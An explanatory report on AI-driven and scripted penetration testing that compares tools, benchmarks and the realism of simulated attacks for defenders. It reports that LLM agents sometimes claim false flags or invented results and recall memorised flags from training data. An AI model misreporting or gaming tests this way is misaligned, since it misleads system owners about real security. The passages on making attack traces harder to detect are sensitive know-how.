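# AI-driven red teaming and automated penetration testing: how realistic are adaptive simulated attacks compared with fixed scripts?

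## What is a simulated attack, and what would make it realistic?

A simulated attack is an attempt to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. The attackers, who may be people or programs, use the methods of real intruders but stay within an agreed scope, which is the set of systems and actions the owner has authorised. They then report how they got in. The practice is nearly as old as shared computers. In the 1970s the United States government had "tiger teams" of specialists attack its own machines, and they almost always succeeded. Such testing is now routine. The British government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires teams that build public digital services to test them this way, and recommends that they keep doing so while they build.

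Organisations pay for simulated attacks to find weaknesses early. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likens the exercise to a health check, which catches high blood pressure while a doctor can still treat it. An attack also yields information that no review of documents would. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists examples such as how skilled an intruder would have to be to succeed and whether the defenders would notice and respond.

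Skilled testers are expensive, and their work can bring a live system down. For those reasons, NIST thought one full test a year might be enough. Networks change much faster than that, so software that can attack on a schedule is appealing. Most such software has run scripted tests, in which someone sets the attack steps and their order in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Good human testers have always worked this way, and programs built on language models now can too. Whether this makes a test more realistic depends on the kind of test and on what "realistic" means.

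### Five kinds of test

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest kind of simulated attack, and barely an attack. Software lists the machines on a network, works out which programs and versions they run, and compares these with a database of known weaknesses. It quickly finds missing patches and careless settings, but it also produces false positives, which are reported weaknesses that don't exist or don't matter. NIST therefore wants an expert to read the output. A scanner also rates each weakness alone, even though several minor ones can combine into a serious one, so a page of "low" ratings may leave the owner, in NIST's words, "falsely confident".

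In a penetration test, someone tries to exploit the weaknesses. According to the Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used list of security controls, a penetration test goes beyond a vulnerability test's list of weaknesses to learn how far an attacker could get and what business processes or data would suffer. NIST divides the job into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. When an attack yields something, such as a password or a view of another part of the network, the tester returns to discovery. If the tester can't exploit one weakness, they try another. The owner receives a set of findings, each a distinct weakness, and a finding counts as valid only when evidence confirms it.

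A red team exercise has a goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and tests the defenders as well as the machines. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe the aim as reaching the objective undetected, to show what a successful breach would do to the organisation. The federal control text that ATO Pathways reproduces includes methods aimed at people, such as deceptive emails, telephone calls and looking over their shoulders. NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise* adds that the exercise should reflect "real-world conditions". A red team exercise is poorly suited to producing a full list of weaknesses, because the team needs only one way in. NIST observes that testers who work in secret normally take the most basic one and leave many other weaknesses unfound.

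*Adversary Emulation and Red Teaming* (Strom, Schulz and Nickels, 2021) defines adversary emulation as mimicking a known threat, using intelligence about that threat to decide what the red team does. It argues that many teams have a favourite toolkit that works every time, but don't know how far it overlaps with the techniques of the groups likely to attack their client. It recommends comparing the two. One worked example compares the techniques of a commercial attack tool with those that public reports attribute to OilRig, an Iranian group, and starts with the techniques they share.

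Breach and attack simulation focuses on an organisation's security controls rather than on the attacker. Software repeatedly runs prepared attack techniques to see whether the organisation's security products block or detect them. A team can also do this by hand on a small scale, one technique at a time. Strom, Schulz and Nickels describe a team that has written an alert for intruders who look for shared folders. The team performs that action, but no alert appears. It finds that the machine's logs were never reaching the monitoring system, and fixing the logging produces a measurable improvement.

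People use these terms inconsistently, even in publications with the same first author. The emulation guide by Strom and colleagues treats emulation as a type of red teaming, whereas the ATT&CK paper by Strom and colleagues reserves "red teaming" for exercises that don't use intelligence on known threats. Sellers use the terms even more loosely. "Automated penetration testing" can mean a fixed sequence of known exploits or a system that plans its own route, so readers can learn very little about what a product does from its label.

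### A shared catalogue of attacker behaviour

People usually compare tests with real attacks by describing both in terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on it began in 2013, to record how persistent, well-resourced intruders behaved inside companies' Windows networks.

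In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as learning about the network. A technique is a means to that goal, and many techniques are divided into more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is exactly how a particular attacker has carried out a technique. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 version for company networks, with entries on 178 attacker groups. The same release adds an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

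ATT&CK gives a red team and the defenders it attacked the same names for the same actions, so MITRE (2026) fairly calls it a "common language". MITRE also uses the catalogue to test security products against emulated attackers, and MITRE (2025) reported the first round of these tests to include an attack on cloud systems. The catalogue is easy to misuse as a checklist, which the ATT&CK paper warns against. For example, it lists looking up a computer's network settings because intruders do this, but technicians do it all day too, so an alert on every instance would overwhelm analysts. There is also more than one way to look up the settings, and defenders who record one way may miss another. So if a test "covers" a technique by performing it in a single way, it shows whether the defenders catch that way but gives little evidence about the others.

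### When the tester is an AI

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It acts, reads the result and acts again until it stops. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools, a memory, a plan and sometimes helper agents. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and scaffold, and may not hold if either changes.

Researchers often test such agents in practice environments, such as capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger environment that simulates a network for attack and defence exercises, where an attacker may have to pass through several machines to reach the goal.

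"AI red teaming" has two meanings. It often refers to testing an AI model for unsafe behaviour, for instance by trying to get it to explain how to make a weapon. This report uses the other meaning, in which an AI tests computer networks by attacking them.

### Five parts of realism

To check whether a test is realistic, we need to split that broad term into five facts that the test's designers can write down: the target, the defenders, the attacker's starting knowledge and access, the time and limits, and the attacker's behaviour, including the traces it leaves.

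A simulated attack can target a live network or one built for the test. A live network is the most realistic target, but NIST cautions that even experienced testers cannot eliminate the risk of damaging it. A purpose-built network avoids that risk, but it contains only what its builders thought to include. How much this limits the test's realism is an empirical question.

Defenders may be absent, warned of the test or unaware of it. An active defender is a person or system that watches for the attack during the test and tries to stop it. Tests that the IT staff know about cost less and carry less risk, and NIST reports that organisations choose them more often. Secret tests give a better picture of everyday security, because nobody is unusually alert. They also need more care, so some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure staff do not launch a full emergency response to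 the test.

How much knowledge and access a realistic simulated attacker starts with depends on which attacker is being simulated. An outsider begins with little more than a range of network addresses. An insider, or an intruder who has already stolen a password, begins with an account and some idea of where things are. NIST advises testers who will play both parts to play the outsider first, since they cannot forget what they learned inside. Testers also sometimes ask administrators to let their scanning traffic through the firewall. NIST notes that the results then misrepresent what an outside attacker could do, but may represent a malicious employee rather well.

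Time and limits nearly always favour the defenders in a simulated attack, because testers work under a contract while real attackers can take as long as they need. The system's owner may also forbid certain tools, restrict the work to certain hours or stop it one step short of harm. Testers who want to stay unnoticed have to work slowly, which leaves them less time for the rest of the test. The federal control text on penetration testing, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes a test as measuring resistance to adversaries within stated constraints, which include time, resources and skills. Surviving a two-week test therefore doesn't show that a system would survive a longer attack.

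That leaves the attacker's behaviour and its traces. Defenders see an intrusion only through traces such as log entries, network traffic and altered files, and two attackers who reach the same server through the same weakness can leave quite different ones. Planners of an emulation therefore study more than a group's list of techniques. Strom and colleagues advise them to find out whether the group takes what it can and leaves or moves slowly and quietly, and whether it changes technique to suit its surroundings. Adaptive tests can most naturally claim greater realism on this last point, but it concerns only one of the five parts. An AI agent that picks its own route through a cyber range with no defenders may behave more like an intruder than a script does, but the artificial target and the lack of defenders are still unrealistic.

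MITRE's early exercises were realistic in some respects but not in others. From 2010, a project called FMX gave its researchers the use of part of the company's working network, where they periodically imitated known attackers while colleagues hunted for them. The network was real, and the attackers' behaviour was based on documented intrusions. But the defenders were actively hunting on a heavily monitored network, which few companies could match routinely. The project also assumed that the intruder was already inside. Catching an emulated attacker was therefore good evidence that the hunters' methods could work on a real network, but poor evidence that a typical company would have caught the same attacker. The exercises did not test whether the attacker could have got in.

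### Realistic or repeatable

The test that scores highest on all five parts is the wrong one for some purposes. The team with the broken logging needed to perform exactly the same action before and after the repair. If the second attack had taken another route, an alert would not have shown whether the repair had worked. NIST values repeatable methods for this consistency, which a fixed script provides easily.

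Real attackers change their procedures and respond to what they find. A tester who does the same, human or AI, may take a different path through the same network each time, so a change in the result could mean either that the defences changed or that the attacker chose differently. Suppose an adaptive attacker reaches its goal in six out of ten runs before a new firewall rule and in four out of ten afterwards. That drop is weak evidence that the rule helped, because even if the true chance of success was one in two throughout, a gap of two or more successes in either direction would occur in about half of all such comparisons.

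More runs would help separate luck from improvement, but someone has to reset the network to its starting state each time. That is easy enough in a cyber range and seldom possible in a working company. An owner who wants both an adaptive attacker and a trustworthy before-and-after comparison will therefore probably have to give up testing on the live network.

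## How faithfully do fixed scripts reproduce an attack?

A scripted test takes a technique from a catalogue, usually ATT&CK, performs it on a machine in the network and records how the defences respond. The technique counts as blocked if a security product stopped it, detected if it worked but set off an alert, and missed if it worked without setting off an alert. The software then moves to the next technique on its list.

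On its own, attack software can detect whether its action worked, but not whether anyone noticed. *SoK*, a survey of free attack emulators (Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, 2020), points out that these tools have no information about the security and monitoring products around them. Users of free tools therefore have to match alerts to actions by hand, while commercial products often connect to the monitoring system and match them automatically.

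Atomic Red Team is a free library of small tests, most of which perform a single technique. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) reports that the library has tests for 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics. Caldera, a free platform from MITRE, can run several actions in sequence. Its central server sends instructions to small programs on the target machines, and these programs carry out the instructions and report back. Caldera's documentation calls the programs "agents", though they contain no language model. MITRE's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* presents Caldera as a way to save time on routine testing.

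Commercial breach and attack simulation does similar work on a schedule. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) uses the term for tools that attack a live environment rather than a model of one. The attacks produce real event logs, which the owner can use to check the monitoring tools.

### How much planning the tools do

Atomic Red Team can fairly be called "static" because it has no planner, so a person or another program must decide what runs and when. Whether Caldera is static depends on its settings. Its default planner, described in *Basic Usage*, runs a list of actions in the order the user gave. The batch planner runs every action whose requirements it can meet, then checks whether the results have made other actions possible. For example, an action that needs a username must wait until an earlier action has found one.

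Users can also write planners that branch. The example in Caldera's *How to Build Planners* tries to gain higher privileges on a machine, and if that fails, it collects data immediately in case it loses access. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues describe another option, the Look Ahead Planner. The user assigns values to certain actions, such as copying out sensitive files, and the planner finds the earlier steps that lead to them.

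With any of these planners, Caldera adapts in a limited sense, because results affect what it does next, but it can still behave quite unlike a person. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson (2026) ran Caldera with the batch planner in a cyber range. When it started on a Linux machine, it created about 200 implants on that machine and ran the same commands on each.

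Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, who develop Caldera, write in *CALDERA* (2022) that decoys such as fake passwords would easily throw off a simple strategy, which would keep trying them until none were left. They call this "a poor analogue to human adversaries". Most automated tools also produce the same sequence every time they run, according to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, so a defender who has seen one run knows what to expect from the next.

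Some companies now advertise products that work out attack routes from the current state of the network, and much of the criticism of "static playbooks" comes from companies selling replacements. Academic critics are often promoting their own tools too, but several have published their methods and logs. Their most specific evidence is about the traces that scripted attacks leave.

### What the logs show

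Elgh's (2022) master's thesis, *Comparison of adversary emulation tools for reproducing behavior in cyber attacks*, measured how noisy the tools are by counting the events that Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, recorded in five controlled experiments on a Windows system, each with one attack scenario. Three of the experiments compared Caldera and Invoke-AtomicRedTeam, a program that runs Atomic Red Team's tests, with a person doing the same things by hand. On average, the manual runs produced 78.4% fewer events than Caldera and 83.9% fewer than Invoke-AtomicRedTeam, so the tools produced very roughly five and six times as many events, respectively, as the person did.

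The other two experiments compared tools with each other. Red Team Automation caused fewer events than Invoke-AtomicRedTeam, while ATTPwn and Caldera caused about the same number but of different kinds. Holm and Helgeson report that ATTPwn caused more events for new processes and network traffic, and Caldera more for changes to Windows settings and deleted files. So a detection rule tuned on one tool's output might do poorly on another's.

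Counting events is a crude measure, since one revealing log entry can matter more than a thousand routine ones. The manual runs were also emulations, not recorded break-ins. In *AttackMate*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) presented a free tool they had built that follows a written playbook but needs no implant and can type into programs as a person would. They scripted three scenarios in both AttackMate and Caldera, using each tool in the way most natural to it, and compared the contents of the resulting log entries.

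In one scenario, the attacker gains higher privileges by altering a file. Caldera could not use an ordinary text editor, so it changed the file with a single automated command, and the log recorded both the command and the malicious text. AttackMate opened the file in an editor, and the log recorded only that step. Caldera's implant also left a series of processes under several user accounts, while AttackMate's activity started directly under the account it had broken into.

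The next scenario was a recording of network traffic. When a person starts and then interrupts the recording, the system logs both events. Caldera can't interrupt a running program, so the second entry never appeared. Using a timer to stop the recording fixed this, but the timer itself also appeared in the logs.

When the attacker moved to another machine, Caldera opened a new, brief connection for every command. Sending the commands together avoided the repeated connections but left less than a tenth of a second between commands, too fast for a person typing. AttackMate kept one connection open and paused on the attacker's side, where the pauses left no trace.

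These comparisons are fairly good evidence that Caldera, in ordinary use, leaves traces that a person would not need to leave, but weaker evidence that AttackMate looks human. Landauer and colleagues did not record human attackers for comparison, and they chose scenarios that are hard for conventional tools. They also acknowledge that real attackers automate some of their work, and that enough custom code could make Caldera's logs nearly identical to AttackMate's.

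Another problem is that antivirus software often catches Caldera's implant. Holm and Helgeson summarise an experiment by Orbinato and colleagues in which all five antivirus products tested caught most of Caldera's actions. Testers therefore tend to switch the antivirus off, so the target no longer resembles the machines it represents. The AttackMate comparison was also based on the assumption that nothing would block the implant.

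In an exercise, giveaways like these can teach analysts to recognise the testing tool rather than an intruder. They can also inflate a detection system's score, because the system may be spotting the implant. The same Austrian group has since published labelled attack logs for this kind of research in *CAM-LDS* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026).

Better traces don't require an adaptive attacker, however. AttackMate can skip or repeat a step depending on a result, but otherwise it follows its script. Its advantage comes from how it carries out each step. An AI agent that sent its commands through a Caldera implant would presumably leave much the same traces as Caldera, however well it chose them. Defenders also don't always recognize an automated attack. Landauer and colleagues cite a study of Lore, run by its developers, in which people defending a network in an exercise apparently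 could not tell the tool from a human red team. Lore chooses its actions with rules and machine learning.

### What a fixed script does well

The best reason to use a script is that it can repeat the same actions exactly. *Practical Purple Teaming*, a No Starch Press book on exercises in which attackers and defenders work together, advises teams to keep their test cases constant so they can see whether detection has improved or worsened. It adds that old test cases lose relevance as attackers change their methods.

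Public tests of security products need to repeat the same attack to be fair to competitors. In MITRE's evaluations, the products face the same emulated attack, so a difference between two results reflects something about the products. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported that 11 of 14 products had passed its enterprise test, a figure that would mean little if each product had faced a different attacker.

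Comparing results across years is harder because MITRE changes the attack. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said in 2025 that the team tries to make each test harder than the last and sometimes misjudges the balance. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, Poireault (2026) reports that the number of vendors in the main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025. At least five vendors have joined a new British programme, PIVOT, in which human hackers imitate known groups and follow each attack to its end. The testers record whether a product only detected the attack, stopped it before serious harm or let the attacker move further in. Results are due in January 2027.

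Clancy also described the evaluations as a chance for vendors to upgrade their products beforehand. That may be good for customers, but it means the scores come from products whose vendors knew a test was coming. Training has a similar problem because people who have practised a scenario can easily recognise it the next time.

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore want an automated attacker to vary its route between exercises, but to repeat a route exactly when someone is comparing defences. They suggest reusing a random seed, a starting number that makes a program's random choices the same each time. This makes a planner more repeatable, though still not quite as repeatable as a script. If a new firewall rule blocks a step, the planner will take another route, and the two runs will no longer contain the same attack.

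With a script, the owner also knows exactly what the test covered, but a raw count of modules can make a tool look more capable than it is. Holm and Helgeson found that Caldera at least partly supports 54% of ATT&CK's techniques, mostly through modules from Atomic Red Team. They counted only modules that were of some use in an attack. Many others in that library, such as one that starts the Windows calculator with raised privileges, only create activity for a detector to find, which helps to check alerts but doesn't advance an attack. In the cyber range, Caldera took over other machines only when it began with administrator rights, though the researchers note that users normally customise it.

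Scripts are also relatively safe to run on working systems, because the owner can inspect every step in advance. Operators can restrict Caldera to a set range of addresses, approve each command and run clean-up instructions that reverse earlier actions. Some risk remains because, as Zilberman and colleagues observe, testers on a working network can't reasonably expect to undo everything the security products did in response. Holm and Helgeson limited their runs to six hours partly because they doubted that many administrators would leave automated attacks running when away from the office.

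### What a pass leaves open

When a fixed script is blocked, the result covers only one way of performing a technique, and a real attacker can try another. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) bases its 37% block rate on more than 338 million simulations. Picus sells attack simulation and has an interest in alarming numbers, but similar reasoning would apply at other rates.

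The same block rate can produce very different chances of a breach, depending on whether the attacker tries again after being blocked. If defences block 37% of actions and an attack needs five successful actions in a row, an attacker who gives up at the first block will succeed about 10% of the time. One who can try a single alternative at each step, with the same odds, will succeed about 48% of the time. This probably overstates the benefit of persistence, because a product that catches one version of a technique will often catch similar versions, and the first block may prompt an analyst to investigate.

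The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which human red teams from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations at once with similar methods. At a water utility, the defenders spotted the malicious emails' payloads as they ran and cut off the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. A script limited to that step would have recorded a clear success for the defenders. CISA's contacts inside the utility then gave the team an ordinary foothold, and from there it took control of the domain, the system that manages the organisation's accounts and machines. The exercise shows how much the utility's security depended on that first block, though it doesn't show that the team would have got back in without help.

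The other organisation, a government services body, detected none of the intrusion. Its tools raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms from normal business buried them. Analysts looked at one genuine alert, on a server that manages other computers, but could not work out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive. A scripted test that checked only whether an alert appeared would have recorded that step as detected.

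## What can AI-based testing tools produce?

A scripted test returns one result for each technique on its list. AI testing tools are meant to produce what a human penetration tester would: a map of the network, a ranked list of suspected weaknesses, demonstrated findings, chains that link several weaknesses, a written report and suggested fixes. Researchers have good evidence that the tools can produce the maps and individual findings, because a program can check both. The evidence for rankings and chains is mixed, and almost nobody has measured the quality of the reports.

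### From planners to agents

Researchers were automating the attacker's choices well before language models. Much of the early work used classical planning. A programmer specifies what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it, and a search program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *HARMer* (2020) reports that Obes and colleagues generated attack routes this way for a penetration-testing tool, and that other researchers tried classical planning for Caldera.

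A classical planner will find a route to the goal if its description of the target contains one, but it needs a complete description, and an attacker starts with almost none. According to *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017), Sarraute and colleagues therefore built a model that represents what the attacker doesn't know and how that changes during the attack. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that computation for such models becomes unmanageable as the network grows, and that they rely on probabilities that are hard to obtain, such as the chance that an exploit will work. Other researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that the resulting strategies transfer poorly to real environments.

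A language model can read a tool's raw output, so it doesn't need a formal description of the target. PentestGPT, which appeared in 2023, used this ability to advise a human tester. It kept a tree of finished and unfinished tasks, chose the next task and wrote instructions for it. The tester ran the commands and pasted back the results. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 alone on 13 practice machines.

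That July 2026 survey sorts 81 papers into six groups. About 35 describe general-purpose testing systems, and 19 describe benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing systems. About a dozen cover tools for one kind of target, such as web applications or wireless networks. Eight cover capture-the-flag systems, five are surveys, and two cover defence.

He and colleagues also trace how the general-purpose designs changed. PentestGPT's successors could run tools themselves, but long tests filled the model's limited context window with old output. Designers then split the work among specialised agents. Since 2025, some groups have trained the models themselves, rewarding them when an attack verifiably succeeds.

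A direct comparison complicates the survey's account, in which each design removed the main obstacle that the previous one had met. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 free systems on the same web challenges with the same model, DeepSeek v3.2. Three single-agent designs finished in the top six on the easy and medium tasks. Two general coding assistants with short instructions, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, outscored most of the specialised systems.

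### The working cycle and its weak points

Most published system diagrams show the same loop. In Wang and colleagues' version, a planner chooses the next action, an executor turns it into a command and runs it, and a perceptor converts the output into facts that the planner uses to revise its plan. The loop repeats until the system reaches its goal, runs out of options or uses up its budget.

A language model planning an attack on its own tends to get sidetracked. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Code download a possible exploit and then abandon it to pursue something unrelated. In one test, Claude Code took 26 steps to break into a machine that their own system, CHECKMATE, entered in three.

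CHECKMATE is a hybrid system that gives much of the planning back to a classical planner. Its programmers supply a library of actions and their preconditions. The planner works out which actions are possible, and a language model picks one and runs it. When an action's result is unpredictable, a language model translates it into new facts for the planner. This lets the system start with incomplete information about the target and add to it as it runs.

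In the December 2025 trial, 88% of CHECKMATE's attempts on 120 practice targets gained an interactive session. On 20 tasks that Claude Code could also solve, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, CHECKMATE needed less than half the time and money. In repeated runs, it solved every task on all three attempts, while Claude Code did so for 75% of them. That consistency would help an owner compare tests before and after a repair. The trial suited CHECKMATE, though, because its library draws on existing catalogues of attacks and the targets contained documented weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also did not test how much a hybrid adds to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.8, which have since overtaken Sonnet 4.5.

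Executors fail when they write a malformed command or misuse a tool. Such errors caused about a fifth of failures in VulnBot, a 2025 multi-agent system, according to a finding cited by He and colleagues. Adding more tools does not solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues reduced the number of tools in one system, its score barely changed.

The system needs memory because a password found in the first hour may matter in the third, but a language model handles a long history less reliably than a short one. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the space for the model's working text was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Many systems therefore store facts in a separate database and show the model only the relevant ones.

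Some systems also look up general hacking knowledge, which can make them perform worse. When Peng and colleagues removed this feature from six systems, three improved markedly. The lookup had been returning material that didn't match the target, and the agents had followed it.

Helper agents reduce the load on memory because each receives only the part of the history it needs. A reconnaissance agent might map the network while another works on a single server. However, information can be lost between agents. Peng and colleagues found that poor memory management made several multi-agent systems perform worse.

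The last part of the loop checks findings, because language models invent them. In capture-the-flag tasks, a system proves success by finding a hidden string called a flag. Eight of the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported at least one false flag, sometimes because the system had mistaken a piece of encoded text for the real one. The problem persisted with stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In a real test, an error like this could make the system stop early and report a break-in that never happened.

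*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict checker in the 2026 version of PentestGPT. The model has two roles: a supervisor that picks a task and an executor that carries it out. An ordinary program with no language model in it controls the loop, and it accepts an observation only if the text is an exact excerpt from real tool output. This blocks invented output but does not prevent misreadings of genuine output. For example, the rule would not have caught an error in a run of the older PentestGPT, in which the agent found a real web path inside a program and treated it as a memory address for the rest of the run.

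### How good is each output?

A list of machines, open ports and running services is the easiest output to get. Wang and colleagues' older systems mostly managed this step even when they could go no further. *PentestEval*, a benchmark by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), uses a fixed set of conventional tools for it instead of the language model. An agent's list can still be incomplete. Claude Code scanned every port in one session but only the most common thousand in another, so it could miss a service on an unusual port.

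Ranking the suspected weaknesses takes more judgement. To measure that judgement, Yang and colleagues built 12 vulnerable web systems based on real incidents. Three experienced testers independently worked through each system in stages, and nine language models then attempted the same stages. At each stage, the models received the testers' answer to the previous one, so an early mistake could not lower a model's later scores.

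| Stage | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Ranking what to attack next | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' priorities |
| Writing a working exploit | 0.26 | Share that achieved the intended effect |
| Repairing a faulty exploit | 0.60 | Share that then ran without errors |

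The scores in the table measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. The repair score, for instance, doesn't require the attack to work. The ranking score is the most revealing, because sorting weaknesses by their published severity scored almost the same, 0.245. The models tended to judge each weakness separately, much as a vulnerability scanner does, and miss that one had to come before another. When Yang and colleagues told them the correct aim of each step, the ranking score doubled to 0.50.

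These scores are dated. The benchmark first appeared in December 2025 and covered nine models, the newest of which included Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since overtaken all nine. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the original PentestGPT design solved 27% of 104 web challenges with GPT-4o and 42% with GPT-5, which suggests how much a better model can raise scores.

A demonstrated finding has stronger evidence behind it than a ranking, because a successful attack leaves proof, such as a flag or a working session. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that their redesigned PentestGPT v2 solved up to 91% of the same web challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 61% for the best of the older designs. But every challenge was known to be solvable, and a model's training data may have included some of the solutions. A paper by He and colleagues cites a study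 that found 71 cases of an agent recalling a flag rather than working it out.

A live competition gives a cleaner test because nobody has published the answers yet. In 2025, PentestGPT v2, using Claude Opus 4.1, entered a competition run by the training company Hack The Box and broke into 10 of 13 new machines. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two rated "insane", the top category. This is strong evidence that such tools can demonstrate weaknesses they haven't seen before, at least on machines designed to be broken into.

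Results for attack chains vary widely. When Peng and colleagues' systems had to combine several weaknesses, they completed the chain in only 16.67% of attempts. Incalmo, a system that separates planning from execution and keeps a running map of possible routes, succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated company networks, according to He and colleagues, while the best single agent succeeded in three.

Part of this spread comes from differences in the targets. Developers often test a system on tasks they chose themselves, and that choice can greatly affect the score. PentestAgent, an earlier system, scored 74.2% on its own benchmark and 21% on a shared one, according to He and colleagues. It would be unwise to read Incalmo's 37 out of 40 as a success rate for company networks in general.

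A tool can also propose an attack chain without carrying it out. ChainReactor, which uses a classical planner and no language model, looks for ways to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. On rented cloud machines, it rediscovered 16 known chains and found some new ones. Wang and colleagues note that a person has to execute its plans, so each plan is a well-reasoned hypothesis until someone tries it.

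Many tools can write a report, but none of the 19 benchmarks in the survey uses the report as its main measure, so there is little basis for judging whether an AI-written report explains the risk correctly, omits something important or would help a system's owner decide what to fix first. Agents often invent results, so a convincing style is poor evidence of a report's quality.

Suggested fixes have somewhat better evidence behind them, at least when the fix is a code change. The survey reports results from CyberGym-E2E, a 2026 benchmark of 920 tasks. Agents succeeded 82.3% of the time when they only had to write the patch, but only 7.6% of the time when they also had to find the weakness and prove it. Much of the advice in a penetration test, such as separating two parts of a network or removing an old account, doesn't involve changing code, so the benchmark doesn't test it.

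### Why agents fall short

Errors at one stage of an attack make the next stage less likely to succeed. Yang and colleagues showed this with a simple pipeline using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It completed 31% of attacks from start to finish. Giving it the experts' list of weaknesses raised the figure to 50%, and adding their filtering and priorities raised it to 67%. In the remaining third of the runs, the system couldn't carry out the attack even with all of this information.

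With the same model, the original PentestGPT completed 39% of attacks when human experts worked with it and 31% when a program carried out its advice. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, completed 3% and 6%, while a conventional template-based scanner completed 11%. These figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that autonomy alone doesn't make a tool better than a script.

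Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of five systems to find the causes. They attributed 42% of the failures to capability gaps, such as a missing tool, a wrong command or a misread result, and the other 58% to problems with planning or memory. Some agents lost information they had found, while others committed to one route too early, kept exploring without attacking, or completed separate steps but couldn't combine them. Capability gaps were the main cause of failure on short web tasks. On GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines, 79% of failures persisted after the tools improved.

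The paper argues that the planning failures all happen because agents can't tell how hard a task is while they are doing it. An experienced tester who has failed five times usually tries something else, but an agent may keep going because it has no estimate of how many steps remain.

PentestGPT v2 estimates how hard an attack route will be from how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the model's context window is and how often its attempts have succeeded so far. A confirmed password counts as stronger evidence than a guess based on a version number. If a route looks hard, the system gathers more information, and it abandons the route if it stays hard after several attempts.

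Adding difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability failures unchanged, which supports the diagnosis. On GOAD, the system took over two machines with or without better tools, three with the new planner, and four with the memory as well. These gains are small and come from one network, and the system's own designers ran the test. The method's rules can also make the system abandon a correct route, as happened after three failures on one practice machine with an undocumented protocol.

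Gelei Deng, the first author of both this paper and the original PentestGPT, also co-wrote *PentestEval* and the July survey, so the four papers' agreement about planning is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. In a more independent check in September 2026, Lovelace and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older one used Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and a person typed in its commands but made no decisions. The newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran by itself.

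The older system solved the easiest machine in all five trials but neither of the others, where it completed between seven and nine of 14 subtasks. The newer system solved all three machines in every trial that counted. Both the model and the design had changed, so the study does not show which produced the gain. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that both can matter. When they replaced either Claude Code with another agent or Sonnet 4.5 with a weaker model, the system pinpointed no exploitable weaknesses.

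Lovelace and colleagues also gave the agents a record of everything already explored, to test whether forgetting was limiting their performance. The record didn't improve outcomes, but the test was weak because the newer system never repeated a search on these short tasks, so there was nothing forgotten for the record to restore.

They then made three exploratory runs on Enigma, a harder machine, using the more recent Claude Opus 5 without the extra memory. In all three, the agent used up its 60 decisions without getting in. It had its notes from earlier work but did not act on them. Instead, it kept dividing the same two services into ever smaller things to examine, and the final records of two runs contain no attempted attack. A longer memory would therefore probably not have helped on this machine, though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken Opus 5 and may do better.

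## Do adaptive tools find more than scripts in the same test?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an adaptive attacker ought to get further than a script. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of working. A script that stops at its first failure completes the attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An adaptive attacker that has one alternative for each step, also with a 90% chance of working, fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. It therefore completes the attack about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

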